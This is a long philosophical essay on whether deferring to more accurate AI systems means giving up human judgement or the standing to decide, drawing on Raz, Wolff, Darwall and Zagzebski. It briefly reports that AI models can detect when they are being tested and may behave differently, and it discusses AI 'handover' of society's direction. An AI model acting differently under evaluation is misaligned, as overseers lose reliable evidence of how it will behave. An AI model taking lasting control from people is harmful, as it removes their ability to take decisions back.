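# Does deferring to more accurate AI decisions require people to give up their own judgement?

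## What does it mean to defer to a decision procedure, and what might be given up?

To defer to a source is to accept its answer or act on its recommendation because it came from that source. People defer to doctors, judges, maps and calculators every day. Philosophers have long argued over whether people who defer give something up, and whether what they lose is independent thought or the right to decide. That argument now also applies to computer systems that answer some questions more accurately than trained people do.

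Suppose a hospital uses a system that reads scans to decide whether a patient has a certain disease. Later tests show that, over many patients, the system is right in 90% of cases, while one of the hospital's doctors, reading the same scans, is right in 70%. The system is an example of a decision procedure, which here means any fixed way of reaching decisions, whether a person, an institution, a market or a machine carries it out. Now suppose the doctor reads a scan as clear, but the system flags it.

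### Believing, acting, delegating, handing over

The hospital's doctor defers in belief if she thought the scan was clear, learns of the flag, and now thinks the disease likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes this from deference in action. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, while a directive from someone with authority over the patient gives the patient a reason to do something. The hospital's doctor might order a biopsy because the rules require one after every flag, but still think the patient healthy. Or she might believe the system but order nothing, because the patient is 94 and has asked for no more treatment.

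A doctor can agree with an AI system's flag without deferring to it. If the flag prompts her to look at the scan again, and she concludes that the patient is ill because she sees a shadow she had missed, she is using her own judgement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a narrower kind of deference, in which a person relies on another because she perceives it as more capable than herself. This roughly fits a doctor who accepts the flag because she thinks the system reads scans better than she does. It leaves out a colleague who follows every flag because he fears a reprimand, though he is also deferring. It does include people who defer to a source that is worse than they are, as long as they perceive it as more capable.

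The hospital might go further and stop asking its doctors. The system's answer goes straight into the patient's record and sets off the next step in treatment, and a doctor checks a sample of cases each month. This is delegation, which means letting another make a decision while keeping the power to take it back. The hospital can switch the system off and return the scans to its staff if it still employs people who can read them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The study suggests how the power to take a decision back could weaken without anyone choosing to give it up, though the report calls for more research before anyone draws firm conclusions about such effects.

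Suppose, finally, that every hospital does the same, medical schools stop teaching people to read scans, and the only check on each system is another system. Nobody could then take the decision back, even if the law allowed it. Handover is this condition across a whole society, where AI has been given lasting control over society's direction and people have no dependable way to recover it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines the belief he opposes in similar terms, as the view that an all-powerful AI should have ultimate control over humanity's future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the outcome as permanent disempowerment. Delegation differs from handover in that people can still take decisions back, regardless of how many they delegate. A hospital that left every scan to AI for fifty years would still be delegating if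 it could have stopped at any time.

### Judgement and standing

The phrase "giving up one's judgement" conflates two possible losses, that of judgement and that of standing. From here on, judgement means a person's own assessment of what is true or what should be done, formed by weighing reasons. Standing means a person's recognised entitlement to decide a matter, to refuse, to object and to receive an answer.

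A person can lose either their judgement on a question or their standing to decide it, and keep the other. A patient who is untrained and frightened may form no opinion about her scan and leave the question to the hospital. She can still refuse the operation her surgeon proposes, and she need not give a good reason. A prisoner may see exactly what is wrong with the prison's timetable, its kitchen and his own medical care, yet decide none of these things. The hospital's doctor could lose either one. A rule that she must follow every flag would take away her standing on the diagnosis but leave her free to form her own opinion. If she keeps the right to override the system (to act against its recommendation) but has not looked hard at a scan for a year, she has the standing but not much judgement to exercise with it.

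The law in England and Wales deliberately separates the standing to make a decision from skill at making it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide. According to the government's explanatory notes, someone with the necessary ability therefore has a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". The Act still makes standing depend on a minimum of ability. The United Nations CRPD Committee, which oversees the convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, went further in its first general comment, in 2014. It distinguished mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights and duties, and held that a deficit in the first never justifies denying the second. Legal scholars contest that reading, but they disagree about how little skill a person may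 have and still keep her standing. If standing belonged to whoever decides best, patients would have lost it to doctors long before AI was involved.

The two are distinct but support each other, because a right to refuse is worth less to someone who can no longer tell when refusing would be wise. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule and treat competence (understanding, planning and self-regulation) as what lets people hold their own values and act on them.

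### The argument

The case for giving up one's judgement to a better procedure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system decides better than the person does.
2. A person ought to follow whatever decides better.
3. Following it means not using one's own judgement.
4. Therefore the person ought to give up their own judgement.

If the system makes better decisions about scans, it follows at most that the doctor should not use her own judgement about scans. It does not follow that she should give up her judgement on other matters or let her skill at reading scans lapse. Nor does it follow that she or the patient should lose the entitlement to decide. That conclusion would require a further premise, that only the best judge of a matter is entitled to settle it.

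The argument became urgent in 2026, as AI companies began expecting systems to outperform people at most things. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think that humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that refusing becomes irrational once AI prevents disease and disaster better than any person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that people should never surrender their free will to AI, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

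### What "decides better" means

Premise 1 usually rests on an accuracy figure, such as the hospital's 90%. Accuracy is the share of cases a procedure gets right. To calculate it, people must already agree on the question and on a way to find the right answer without relying on the procedure. To treat the more accurate procedure as the better one, they must also agree on how much each kind of mistake matters.

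The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose another hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. A system that returns "healthy" for every scan is worthless, yet it is right 900 times, an accuracy of 90%. A doctor who catches all 100 ill patients but wrongly flags 300 healthy ones is right 700 times, an accuracy of 70%. Let *m* be the harm of missing an illness and *f* the harm of a false alarm. The system does harm of 100*m* and the doctor does harm of 300*f*, so the doctor is the better decision-maker whenever *m* is more than three times *f*. If the miss is an untreated cancer and the false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy, most people would put *m* at far more than three times *f*. In the original example, both kinds of error count the same by assumption, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

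Diagnosis is also an easier case than treatment, because a later test can show who was right. Suppose two patients have the same throat cancer. With surgery they would probably live longer but lose their voice, while with radiotherapy they would keep their voice but probably live fewer years. A system might predict survival very accurately for both patients, but whether it chooses the right treatment depends on how each patient weighs their voice against extra years of life, and they may differ on that without either being mistaken. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority, under which a source is an authority only for a particular person, domain, time and goal. A system could meet that definition for predicting survival but not for deciding which treatment a patient should have.

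A much older argument about politics has the same gap. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out its steps: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, those who know should rule, and so the elite should rule. Many democrats reply that political questions have no true answers, only preferences. Applied to AI, this reply would mean that no system could be more accurate than people on such questions.

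### Where the critics part company

Other critics of premise 1 accept the measure but doubt the evidence. Lange holds that a system qualifies as an authority only if it has shown sustained accuracy in its domain, its reliability is continually checked, and users have some way of noticing when it has gone wrong. In 2025 he thought few systems in use would easily qualify, though some well-tested medical imaging tools came close. Bengio and colleagues add that test conditions differ from real use, and that AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. A score of 90% in a trial is therefore weaker evidence of how a system will perform on next year's patients than it seems. This objection weakens as systems and testing improve, and a critic who relies on it alone would have to accept the conclusion once the evidence is good enough.

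The political philosopher David Estlund argues against premise 2, that one ought to follow whatever decides better. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that knowing better gives anyone authority. He calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He writes that it makes sense to defer to a medical expert, but that the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), arguing that "because I know best", where it is true, is a far more satisfactory ground for deciding than "because there are more of us".

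The word "ought" in premise 2 can have two meanings. It can be advice to someone who wants a correct diagnosis, in which case the premise is hard to reject, and Estlund does not dispute it. People who want others to drive far less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer are giving this kind of advice. "Ought" can also mean that the better decision-maker may command and others must obey, which accuracy alone cannot justify. Accepting the premise in the first sense therefore does not support a conclusion that depends on the second.

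That leaves premise 3, that following the system means not using one's own judgement. The hospital's figures give it some force. If the doctor follows the system every time, she is right in 90% of cases. If she overrides it whenever she disagrees, she is simply going by her own reading again and is back at 70%. Some philosophers, Linda Zagzebski among them, conclude that a person should let an authority's word replace her own reasons, because mixing weaker evidence into stronger risks making the result worse. Lange rejects replacement. On his account the system's answer is one very weighty reason among the doctor's others, and she follows it by default while staying alert to signs that it does not apply, such as a fact about the patient that the system probably did not take into account. (Whether such exceptions raise or lower her accuracy depends on which patients she and the system each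 get wrong.)

Even a doctor who never overrides the system still makes judgements. She has judged that the hospital's figures are honest and that today's patient resembles the ones in the trial. But a defender of premise 3 can fairly reply that these are judgements about the system, not about the scan, which she trained for years to read.

Some opponents of deference accept premise 3 and use it to attack premise 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on her own moral assessment whenever she acts. She violates that duty if she obeys a command because of who gave it, whatever its merits. On Wolff's view, she should therefore refuse to obey even an authority that decides better than she does, unless her own assessment independently leads her to the same act.

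## Does obeying an authority mean giving up one's own judgement?

### Wolff's case against obedience

Wolff's argument depends on how he defines authority and autonomy. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, the opening chapter of *In Defense of Anarchism*, Wolff (1970) defines authority as a right to give commands that others have a duty to obey. Authority differs from power. A robber with a gun can make a man hand over his wallet, but the man doesn't owe it to him, whereas a government that sends a tax bill claims that the taxpayer owes the money. Authority also differs from persuasion. On this definition, someone who does what she was ordered to do only because she has concluded that it is right has not obeyed.

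Wolff argues that people have a duty of autonomy because they can reason about their choices. They must take responsibility for what they do, which means finding out facts, predicting outcomes, examining their motives and criticising their principles. An autonomous person can learn about her obligations from others only as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by following the argument and seeing that it is valid, and not as people learn from an explorer, whose reports of distant places they must take on trust. She makes the final decision about what to do, so she cannot accept that anyone has a right to her obedience. Wolff concludes that if everyone has a continuing duty to be as autonomous as possible, no state has legitimate authority.

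Wolff's anarchist can comply with her own country's laws as a tourist complies with the laws of a country she is visiting, out of prudence or concern for others. On a sinking ship, she would follow the captain's orders because confusion would put lives at risk. She would follow a passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else were following them.

The idea that obeying an authority means giving up one's own judgement is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that someone who gives a command expects others to act for no reason except his will. In 1973 the political theorist Richard Friedman described accepting authority as a surrender of private judgement. This description is not necessarily a criticism, since Hobbes thought people had to make some such surrender to live in peace.

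Wolff allowed that giving up one's own judgement can be reasonable. A patient who lets her doctor decide her treatment gives up her independence of judgement about her health, though not about her legal affairs, and he wondered whether, in a world of technical expertise, "it is ever reasonable not to do so". This fits badly with the rest of his argument, because if a doctor's expertise can excuse the patient for giving up her judgement, it is hard to see why a sufficiently expert state could not excuse the citizen. He did insist that a person who stops deliberating remains responsible for what she does.

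### Raz's reply

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known answer. Gur (2024) points out in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Raz did not deny the moral importance Wolff gave to autonomy. Raz argued instead that people can keep their autonomy and still accept an authority. His account is called the service conception because it makes authority legitimate only when it serves the people subject to it. The core idea, as Owens explains in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, is that letting someone else decide may make you more likely to do what you ought to do anyway.

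Raz gave the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Suppose they are a builder and a homeowner who disagree over a £10,000 bill, and the arbitrator rules that the homeowner owes £6,000.

According to Raz's dependence thesis, an authority's directives should rest on reasons that "already independently apply" to the people they bind (quoted in McBride 2011, *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*). The arbitrator should therefore base her ruling on the contract and the quality of the work, which already bear on what the homeowner owes. She shouldn't toss a coin or favour the builder because he is her cousin.

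The normal justification thesis explains why the two should accept her decision. One person normally has authority over another if the other would probably follow the reasons that apply to him better by treating the person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The builder and the homeowner each exaggerate in their own favour, so both will probably come closer to a fair settlement by accepting the ruling. Whether someone has authority can vary with the person being directed. Raz thought that a government might have authority over most people on the safety of medicines but none over an expert pharmacologist. By the same test, the hospital might be justified in binding its doctor to the more accurate system, but not in binding a colleague who reads scans better than the system does.

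Under the pre-emption thesis, the ruling changes which reasons the homeowner may act on. It gives him a pre-emptive reason to pay £6,000, meaning one that replaces the reasons the arbitrator has already considered. *Just Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do* (Himma, 2007) quotes Raz's description of such a reason as "not just another reason to be added to the others". MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Raz, "Authority and Justification"* contrast this with the view of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for whom a duty to obey the law is one more reason to weigh with the rest.

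Raz objected that weighing the ruling alongside the other reasons would count some of them twice. Suppose the arbitrator took £1,000 off the bill because the roof leaks. If the homeowner takes off another £1,000 for the leak and pays £5,000, he has counted the leak twice. And if both sides go back to their original reasons whenever the ruling seems wrong to them, they still have the dispute they asked the arbitrator to end. But the ruling doesn't replace every reason the homeowner has. If his house burns down and he needs the money for somewhere to sleep, he may have good reason to pay late, because the arbitrator never considered that.

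### Thinking one thing and doing another

The homeowner can obey the arbitrator and still judge the case for himself. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz wrote that the parties to an arbitration may reflect on the case as much as they like, and may criticise the arbitrator for overlooking a reason or misjudging its importance. But they may not act on the reasons that her decision replaced. The homeowner can believe that he owes £4,000, and tell his neighbours so, as long as he pays £6,000. Similarly, a doctor who must follow every flag can record her disagreement in the notes and campaign against the rule.

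This preserves judgement but does not meet Wolff's requirement that an autonomous person make the final decision about what she will do, because the homeowner has not made the final decision about the bill. A defender of Raz can answer that the homeowner decided who should settle the dispute, had reasons for that choice, and can reconsider it if the arbitrator turns out to have taken a bribe. On this view, a person exercises autonomy in choosing the procedure and need not do so again in every case.

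Gur argues that even if the service conception is correct, it doesn't remove the tension between authority and autonomy, because one aspect of autonomy gives way to another. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) goes further, arguing that legitimate authority as Raz describes it is incompatible with a plausible conception of either autonomy or rationality.

Gur's verdict seems the fairer one, and how much autonomy people give up depends on how often they reconsider their choice of procedure. The homeowner chose an arbitrator for one bill. A doctor who decided three years ago to rely on the system, and has followed 9,000 flags since, has judged the system once and has perhaps never judged what to do for those 9,000 patients. Raz's rule leaves her free to form an opinion on each patient, but she has little reason to take care over an opinion that will change nothing.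 A right to disagree in private also does little to preserve people's sense of responsibility. Gur quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who thought that losing this sense was the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority.

Some philosophers accept the idea of authority as a service but doubt that people need to exclude any reasons when they obey. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that people can instead be justified in having habits of obedience, if those habits help them act better than they would by deliberating. A driver who stops at a red light at 3 a.m. probably does so out of habit, without setting aside her reasons for driving on. This account may well describe a busy doctor more accurately than Raz's does, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about her judgement, because she may no longer be forming the private opinion that Raz wanted to leave her.

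### Clear mistakes and great ones

If the homeowner may ignore any of the arbitrator's rulings that are badly wrong, he must work out the right answer himself to know how wrong a ruling is, so the arbitrator saves him no work. Raz therefore distinguished between how large a mistake is and how clear it is.

Raz illustrated this with a sum of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers includes a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if it is out by less than one. Another total might be out by several thousand without anyone being able to tell, unless they added up the numbers again. Raz left open whether clear mistakes release people from a duty to obey. But he thought an authority could still do its job if clear mistakes did release them, because people can spot such mistakes without repeating the authority's work.

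The hospital's doctor could adopt this as a policy. If the system reports a tumour in a kidney that surgeons removed ten years ago, she can reject the report without studying the scan. Missing a large tumour is a far more serious mistake, but if she could find the tumour only by reading the scan carefully for an hour, she would have to do the system's job to discover the error. Suppose the system gets 100 scans in 1,000 wrong, and ten of those errors are obvious from the patients' notes. If she corrects those ten and follows the system on the rest, accuracy rises from 90% to 91%.

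She still follows the remaining 90 wrong answers, some of them perhaps disastrous. The policy also depends on her being honest with herself about which mistakes are obvious. A doctor who finds 40 "clear" mistakes in a week is probably relying on her own readings again.

### Matters people should decide for themselves

The argument so far has assumed that getting the answer right is what matters. In *The Problem of Authority*, a 2006 article revising and defending his account, Raz added a requirement he called the independence condition. Under this condition, an authority is legitimate on a matter only if acting in line with reason on that matter is better than deciding for oneself without the authority's help.

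The choice of a spouse may well fail this test. A program might predict divorce much better than a woman can, so she would be more likely to have a happy marriage if she let it choose her husband. The program would still have no authority over her if choosing for herself matters more than choosing the best husband.

Raz had already used a similar idea to explain a more ordinary case. A man at a cooking class ignores one of his teacher's instructions. The dish would probably turn out better if he followed it, yet it seems odd to think that the teacher could demand his obedience. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) reports that Raz explained this by saying that making one's own decisions is plausibly an important part of living well, so the man may be better off cooking in his own way even if the dinner is worse.

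The independence condition gives patients a much stronger reason to decide for themselves than it gives doctors. A throat cancer patient choosing between keeping her voice and living longer is deciding about her own life, while a doctor reading a scan is deciding about someone else's. Few patients would accept a less accurate diagnosis so that their doctor could reach it herself.

Raz did not list the matters on which deciding for oneself comes first, and Star and Delmas find his statement of the condition a little unclear. People also differ on what those matters are. One patient wants to choose her treatment even if that lowers her chance of survival, while another would find the choice a burden and would rather the surgeon made it. Star and Delmas add that a teacher who knew exactly what was best for her student would often know that he should make his own mistakes, and could instruct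 him to do so. A sufficiently good adviser might therefore have authority to tell people to decide for themselves. A student who then pretended that the teacher was really steering him towards one option would, they write, be acting in bad faith.

### Advice and the right to command

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to the normal justification thesis even for matters on which getting the answer right is all that counts. In an example that McBride quotes, Darwall imagines that he has good reasons to save for retirement, that he would save better if he simply followed a financial expert's instructions, and that he has no sufficient reason not to follow them. The expert seems to pass Raz's test, but Darwall thinks she clearly has no authority over him. She can tell him what he should do, but she has no standing "to tell me to do it", so he might be foolish to spend the money on a boat,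 but he wouldn't be disobeying her.

The expert lacks practical authority, which belongs to a source whose directives give people reasons to act. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) agrees with Raz that authorities create pre-emptive reasons, but argues that they can do so only because people are answerable to them for complying. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, and he owes it to you to move even if he knows more about feet than you do. Star and Delmas explain that Darwall calls such reasons second-personal because one person addresses them to another and both must recognise the claim. Darwall thinks the good results of following someone are the wrong kind of reason to conclude that she has a right to obedience.

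Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the financial expert had no practical authority, but denied that she was a counterexample. She had epistemic authority, which belongs to a source so much better placed to judge a subject that others have strong reason to believe what it says. As McBride reconstructs the reply, the expert at first knows better than Darwall which pension fund he should choose. Once she names it and he believes her, he knows it too. He no longer gains anything by treating her word as a command, so she fails the test. This argument works only if he can know that she is the better judge.

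Rules that coordinate people are different. A driver needs everyone to use the same side of the road, and a legislator can bring that about by choosing one. The driver doesn't want an expert's opinion on which side is better.

Raz's reply costs him something. McBride notes that on these principles the normal justification thesis does not, without some addition, make the expert an epistemic authority either. It also greatly narrows what accuracy can establish. If a source does nothing except give people the right answer, then on Raz's own account it gives them something to believe and has no authority to command them. (Whether they should then discard their own reasons for belief is a separate dispute.)

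Star and Delmas defend Raz more boldly. They argue that an expert of this kind can have practical authority. Suppose a man hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and she orders him out of bed at 7 a.m. They think her order binds him because obeying it is in his interest. They suggest that people resist this conclusion because in real life nobody knows very well what is best for another adult. They think it would no longer seem strange to call a teacher an authority over her student if she knew everything about what was best for him and he had good grounds for believing that she did. Darwall does not think the details of the case make the difference. He had already changed the cooking example so that the man wants only to cook as well as possible, and he still thought the teacher could not demand obedience.

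A critic might reply that the coach's authority comes from the man's agreement to hire her, not from her knowledge. Star and Delmas test this by imagining a stranger who has secretly collected very accurate information about someone and then gives that person a life-changing instruction. Most people would deny that the stranger has any authority. Darwall's supporters can say this is because the person never agreed to it. Star and Delmas answer that Raz can explain it too, because the person has no well-founded trust in the stranger. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz's account therefore needs a further condition, that the person subject to an authority must reliably believe that the authority meets the other conditions.

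Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly each side uses the word "authority". Star and Delmas count a source as a practical authority if a person really ought to follow it, even if nobody could blame him for refusing. The financial expert may well be an authority in that sense. But this doesn't show that Darwall owes her obedience, so it doesn't affect his standing to refuse.

### A machine that only recommends

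The hospital's system is much like the financial expert. It flags scans with no claim to the doctor's obedience, so on Wolff's definition there is no authority for her to resist. She could still give up her autonomy, because people can stop deliberating even when nobody has a right to command them. Whether she does depends partly on what she accepts from the system. If she accepts that a scan shows a tumour, she is learning a fact about the patient, and Wolff expected responsible people to gather facts. His comparison with the explorer was about learning what one ought to do. If the system also recommends surgery, and she books the operation without asking whether it is right for this patient, she has given up the deliberation that Wolff thought was her duty. A written explanation would help only if she followed the reasoning and saw for herself that it was sound.

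On Raz's account, a flag may not be able to have authority. Leiter Reports (2010), a philosophy blog, describes two requirements that Raz placed on authoritative directives. People must be able to understand a directive without considering the reasons behind it, and it must express someone's view about what ought to be done. A doctor can understand a flag without knowing how the system produced it, but a program that sorts images probably has no view about what she ought to do. This would be less obvious for a system that weighed reasons and reached its own conclusions about how people should act. The hospital's managers do have such views, so if they order doctors to follow every flag, the directive comes from them. It binds the doctors if obeying it would help them treat patients better.

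Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, writes that in matters of belief, the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental than the authority people attribute to instruments and theories, because these are products of people's efforts to know things. He also thinks that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the advantage is too small.

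Darwall imagined an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. He thinks the clock has no authority over its owner, even if the owner would do well to treat the recording as a binding order. He also thinks that hiring a person to give the order would make no difference. Star and Delmas disagree, and suggest that even a clock might have practical authority if it reliably gets people to do what they already have reason to do. Some AI products are more like their secretive stranger. A program might gather accurate data about a woman without her knowledge and then tell her to leave her job. By the argument they offer on Raz's behalf, the program would have no authority over her unless she had good grounds to trust it, however good its data.

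On Darwall's view, a machine could still be as good a source of belief as any human expert. McMyler writes in *Theoretical Anarchism* that Darwall thinks relying on what people say ultimately rests on considerations that don't depend on a relationship between speaker and listener. One of these is a record of accuracy, which a machine can have. But even a perfect record would not give the machine a right to command. A doctor who ignores a correct flag therefore doesn't wrong the system, though she may wrong the patient, who is entitled to ask why she ignored a system that is right nine times in ten.

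Superior knowledge can, however, be a good reason to give someone authority. Jäger gives the example of the head of a fire department, who was given executive power because of what she knows about fires and rescues. (Democratic theorists raise further objections to giving people power to govern a country on this basis.) A hospital similarly gives the system authority when it disciplines doctors who override it. Even if the system's output is still called a "recommendation", the doctor now has to obey it, and the managers who made the rule owe her and her patients a justification for it. If she follows a mistaken flag under that rule, the managers share the responsibility, but on Wolff's account she is still answerable for what she did.

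## Should a better source replace one's own reasons for belief?

Raz's homeowner could pay £6,000 and still believe that he owed £4,000. Someone who defers about what to believe can't keep their original belief in this way. If the system flags a scan and the hospital's doctor therefore comes to believe that the patient is ill, she no longer thinks the patient is healthy, so she has no disagreement to record in the notes. Pre-emption could therefore require people to give up more of their judgement when they decide what to believe than when they decide what to do.

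### From action to belief

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to belief. Her aim, she explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), was to show that people who value autonomy can still rationally believe things on authority, including the authority of institutions such as the Catholic Church. On her account, people should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. Their trust in the authority therefore rests on trust in their own judgement.

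Once she has made that judgement, according to Zagzebski, whom Jäger quotes, the authority's belief gives her a reason that "replaces" her other reasons relevant to believing the claim. The doctor may still notice that the tissue looks healthy, but this shouldn't affect what she believes about the patient. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls this view a "Hobbesian approach".

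Zagzebski's main argument, which she took from Raz, is about track records. Suppose the doctor compromises by following the system except when she has a strong impression of her own, and she departs from it on 40 of 1,000 scans. Since she is the weaker reader, suppose the system is right on 30 of those 40 and she is right on the other ten. She would get 880 scans right, compared with 900 if she had always followed the system.

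The same reasoning applies to degrees of confidence. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, imagines an authority who is 78% confident of something. A person who combines the authority's view with her own reasons against it will end up less than 78% confident. She has then moved away from the figure chosen by someone more likely to choose correctly.

But a track record is an average, and the doctor would do better than the system if she could pick out the scans it gets wrong. The argument therefore works only if she can't. The philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann give a reason to think that laypeople usually can't. An expert has normally considered all the evidence a layperson has and weighed it more skilfully. If the layperson then gives her own evidence any extra weight, she moves away from a view that she has good reason to think is more accurate than hers.

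Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, compares hearing an expert's view to learning that a red light is shining on some objects. The objects still look red, but that is no longer evidence that they are red. He holds that an expert's view replaces a layperson's own reasons only within the expert's field, and only if she has no reason to think that the expert overlooked them. It also doesn't replace her reasons if several answers would be equally rational on the same evidence.

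The main alternative is the total evidence view, which holds that people should weigh an authority's word together with their own reasons, no matter how much weight the authority's word gets. Lange lists Jäger, Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Trent Dougherty among its defenders. Dougherty was interested in religious faith, which John Locke had described as assent to a proposition "upon the credit of the proposer". In *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, Dougherty (2014) gives four arguments against Zagzebski and concludes that an approach closer to Locke's is still preferable.

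Lackey suggests that a layperson could adopt an expert's views except when she is sure the expert is wrong. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel repeats Grundmann's answer that laypeople are often sure of false things. Their certainty may come from knowing too little about the subject to see what they have missed.

### Four thousand pills an hour

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Lackey objects that if his word replaces all the patient's own reasons on the matter, she has no reason left to reject it. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding him as an authority. Grundmann thinks this reply fails because the patient would be relying on the same medical reasons that the doctor's word had replaced. Similarly, someone who is told that a red light is shining on some objects can't use their red appearance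 to show that the report is false.

Grundmann himself answers that the patient has other reasons. She has never heard of anyone taking so many pills, which suggests that most doctors would disagree with hers. If a weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes, a viewer can reject the forecast using what she knows about physics. A reader can spot a contradiction in a biology book without being a biologist. The hospital's doctor can likewise reject the report of a tumour in a missing kidney, because she is relying on the surgical record rather than her reading of the scan.

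Grundmann concedes that a patient in an isolated community, with no access to other medical opinion, could be rational to believe that she should take the pills. But he points out that experts say many true things that sound absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers her the chance to switch. In experiments, about 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. If people rejected whatever sounded absurd to them, they would reject mathematicians' correct advice to switch doors as well as the 4,000 pills.

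### Bad authorities

Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are her best guides to the truth. Lackey argues that pre-emption would then stop her using the reasons that might lead her to reject their views. Jäger answers that the leaders aren't authorities under a definition that requires an authority to actually be better placed. He is right, but that is little help to a follower who can't tell that her leaders don't meet the definition. Grundmann accepts that people in a community cut off from outside opinion could rationally believe a trusted pastor who taught that women are morally inferior to men, but he replies that rational beliefs are sometimes false.

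This is a serious problem, but the total evidence view doesn't clearly avoid it. A woman in that community could weigh her own reasons against the pastor's teaching, but if she had learned from childhood to give his word great weight, she would probably still believe him. She needs some reason to trust him less, and the isolation that defeats Grundmann's answer also makes such reasons hard to find.

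Experts can also lie. Lackey cites an American gynaecologist who used his medical standing to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that a procedure is standard practice, pre-emption seems to require her to set aside her doubts. Hexsel replies that pre-emption applies to what an expert believes, and this man doesn't believe what he is saying. A patient who has seen him behave improperly has good reason to think he is lying. She has to judge his honesty for herself, and his medical knowledge doesn't make him a better judge of it than she is.

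### Losing one's own grounds

Suppose the doctor sees a shadow on a scan, concludes that the patient is ill, and then learns that the system has flagged the scan too. Pre-emption tells her to stop basing her belief on the shadow, even though it was a good reason and led her to the right answer. Jäger and Dormandy object that this makes her worse off. Dormandy puts the point in terms of probability. If the flag and the shadow are independent pieces of evidence, then

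Pr(ill | flag and shadow) > Pr(ill | flag),

which means that illness is more probable given both than given the flag alone.

Grundmann replies that the doctor would still be safer relying on the expert source, because she might have reached the right answer by luck. That is a good reason to prefer the flag to the shadow if she can use only one, but Dormandy argues that she can use both. Grundmann's argument about double counting is stronger. If the system flagged the scan because of that same shadow, the flag already includes most of the evidence the shadow provides. Whether her own reason adds anything therefore depends on whether the system has already used it.

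Authorities sometimes overlook things. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, though the instructor may never have considered the reasons behind his calculation.

Sometimes the layperson has a better method than the expert. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a man looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. Constantin and Grundmann say that he can trust his eyes, because the astronomer no longer has the better method for answering this question. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose her authority if the man looked up and saw the comet. It seems less odd if she loses authority only on whether the comet is visible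 tonight and keeps it on when the comet will return. For a similar reason, a patient in pain can reject a doctor's claim that she feels none.

Jäger also objects that pre-emption neglects understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, not to discard their reasons and copy her conclusions. Grundmann answers that belief can come first and understanding later. The pupil accepts what the expert says, then works through the subject as an exercise without letting the result change her belief. Once she regularly reaches the expert's answers by her own reasoning, she has become an expert too and can rely on that reasoning.

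### Can an AI system be an authority?

These arguments were about people, but Rico Hauswald has argued that AI can also be an epistemic authority in a functional sense. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), his reason is that the knowledge gap between user and system, the system's opacity and the user's deference all resemble what happens with human authorities.

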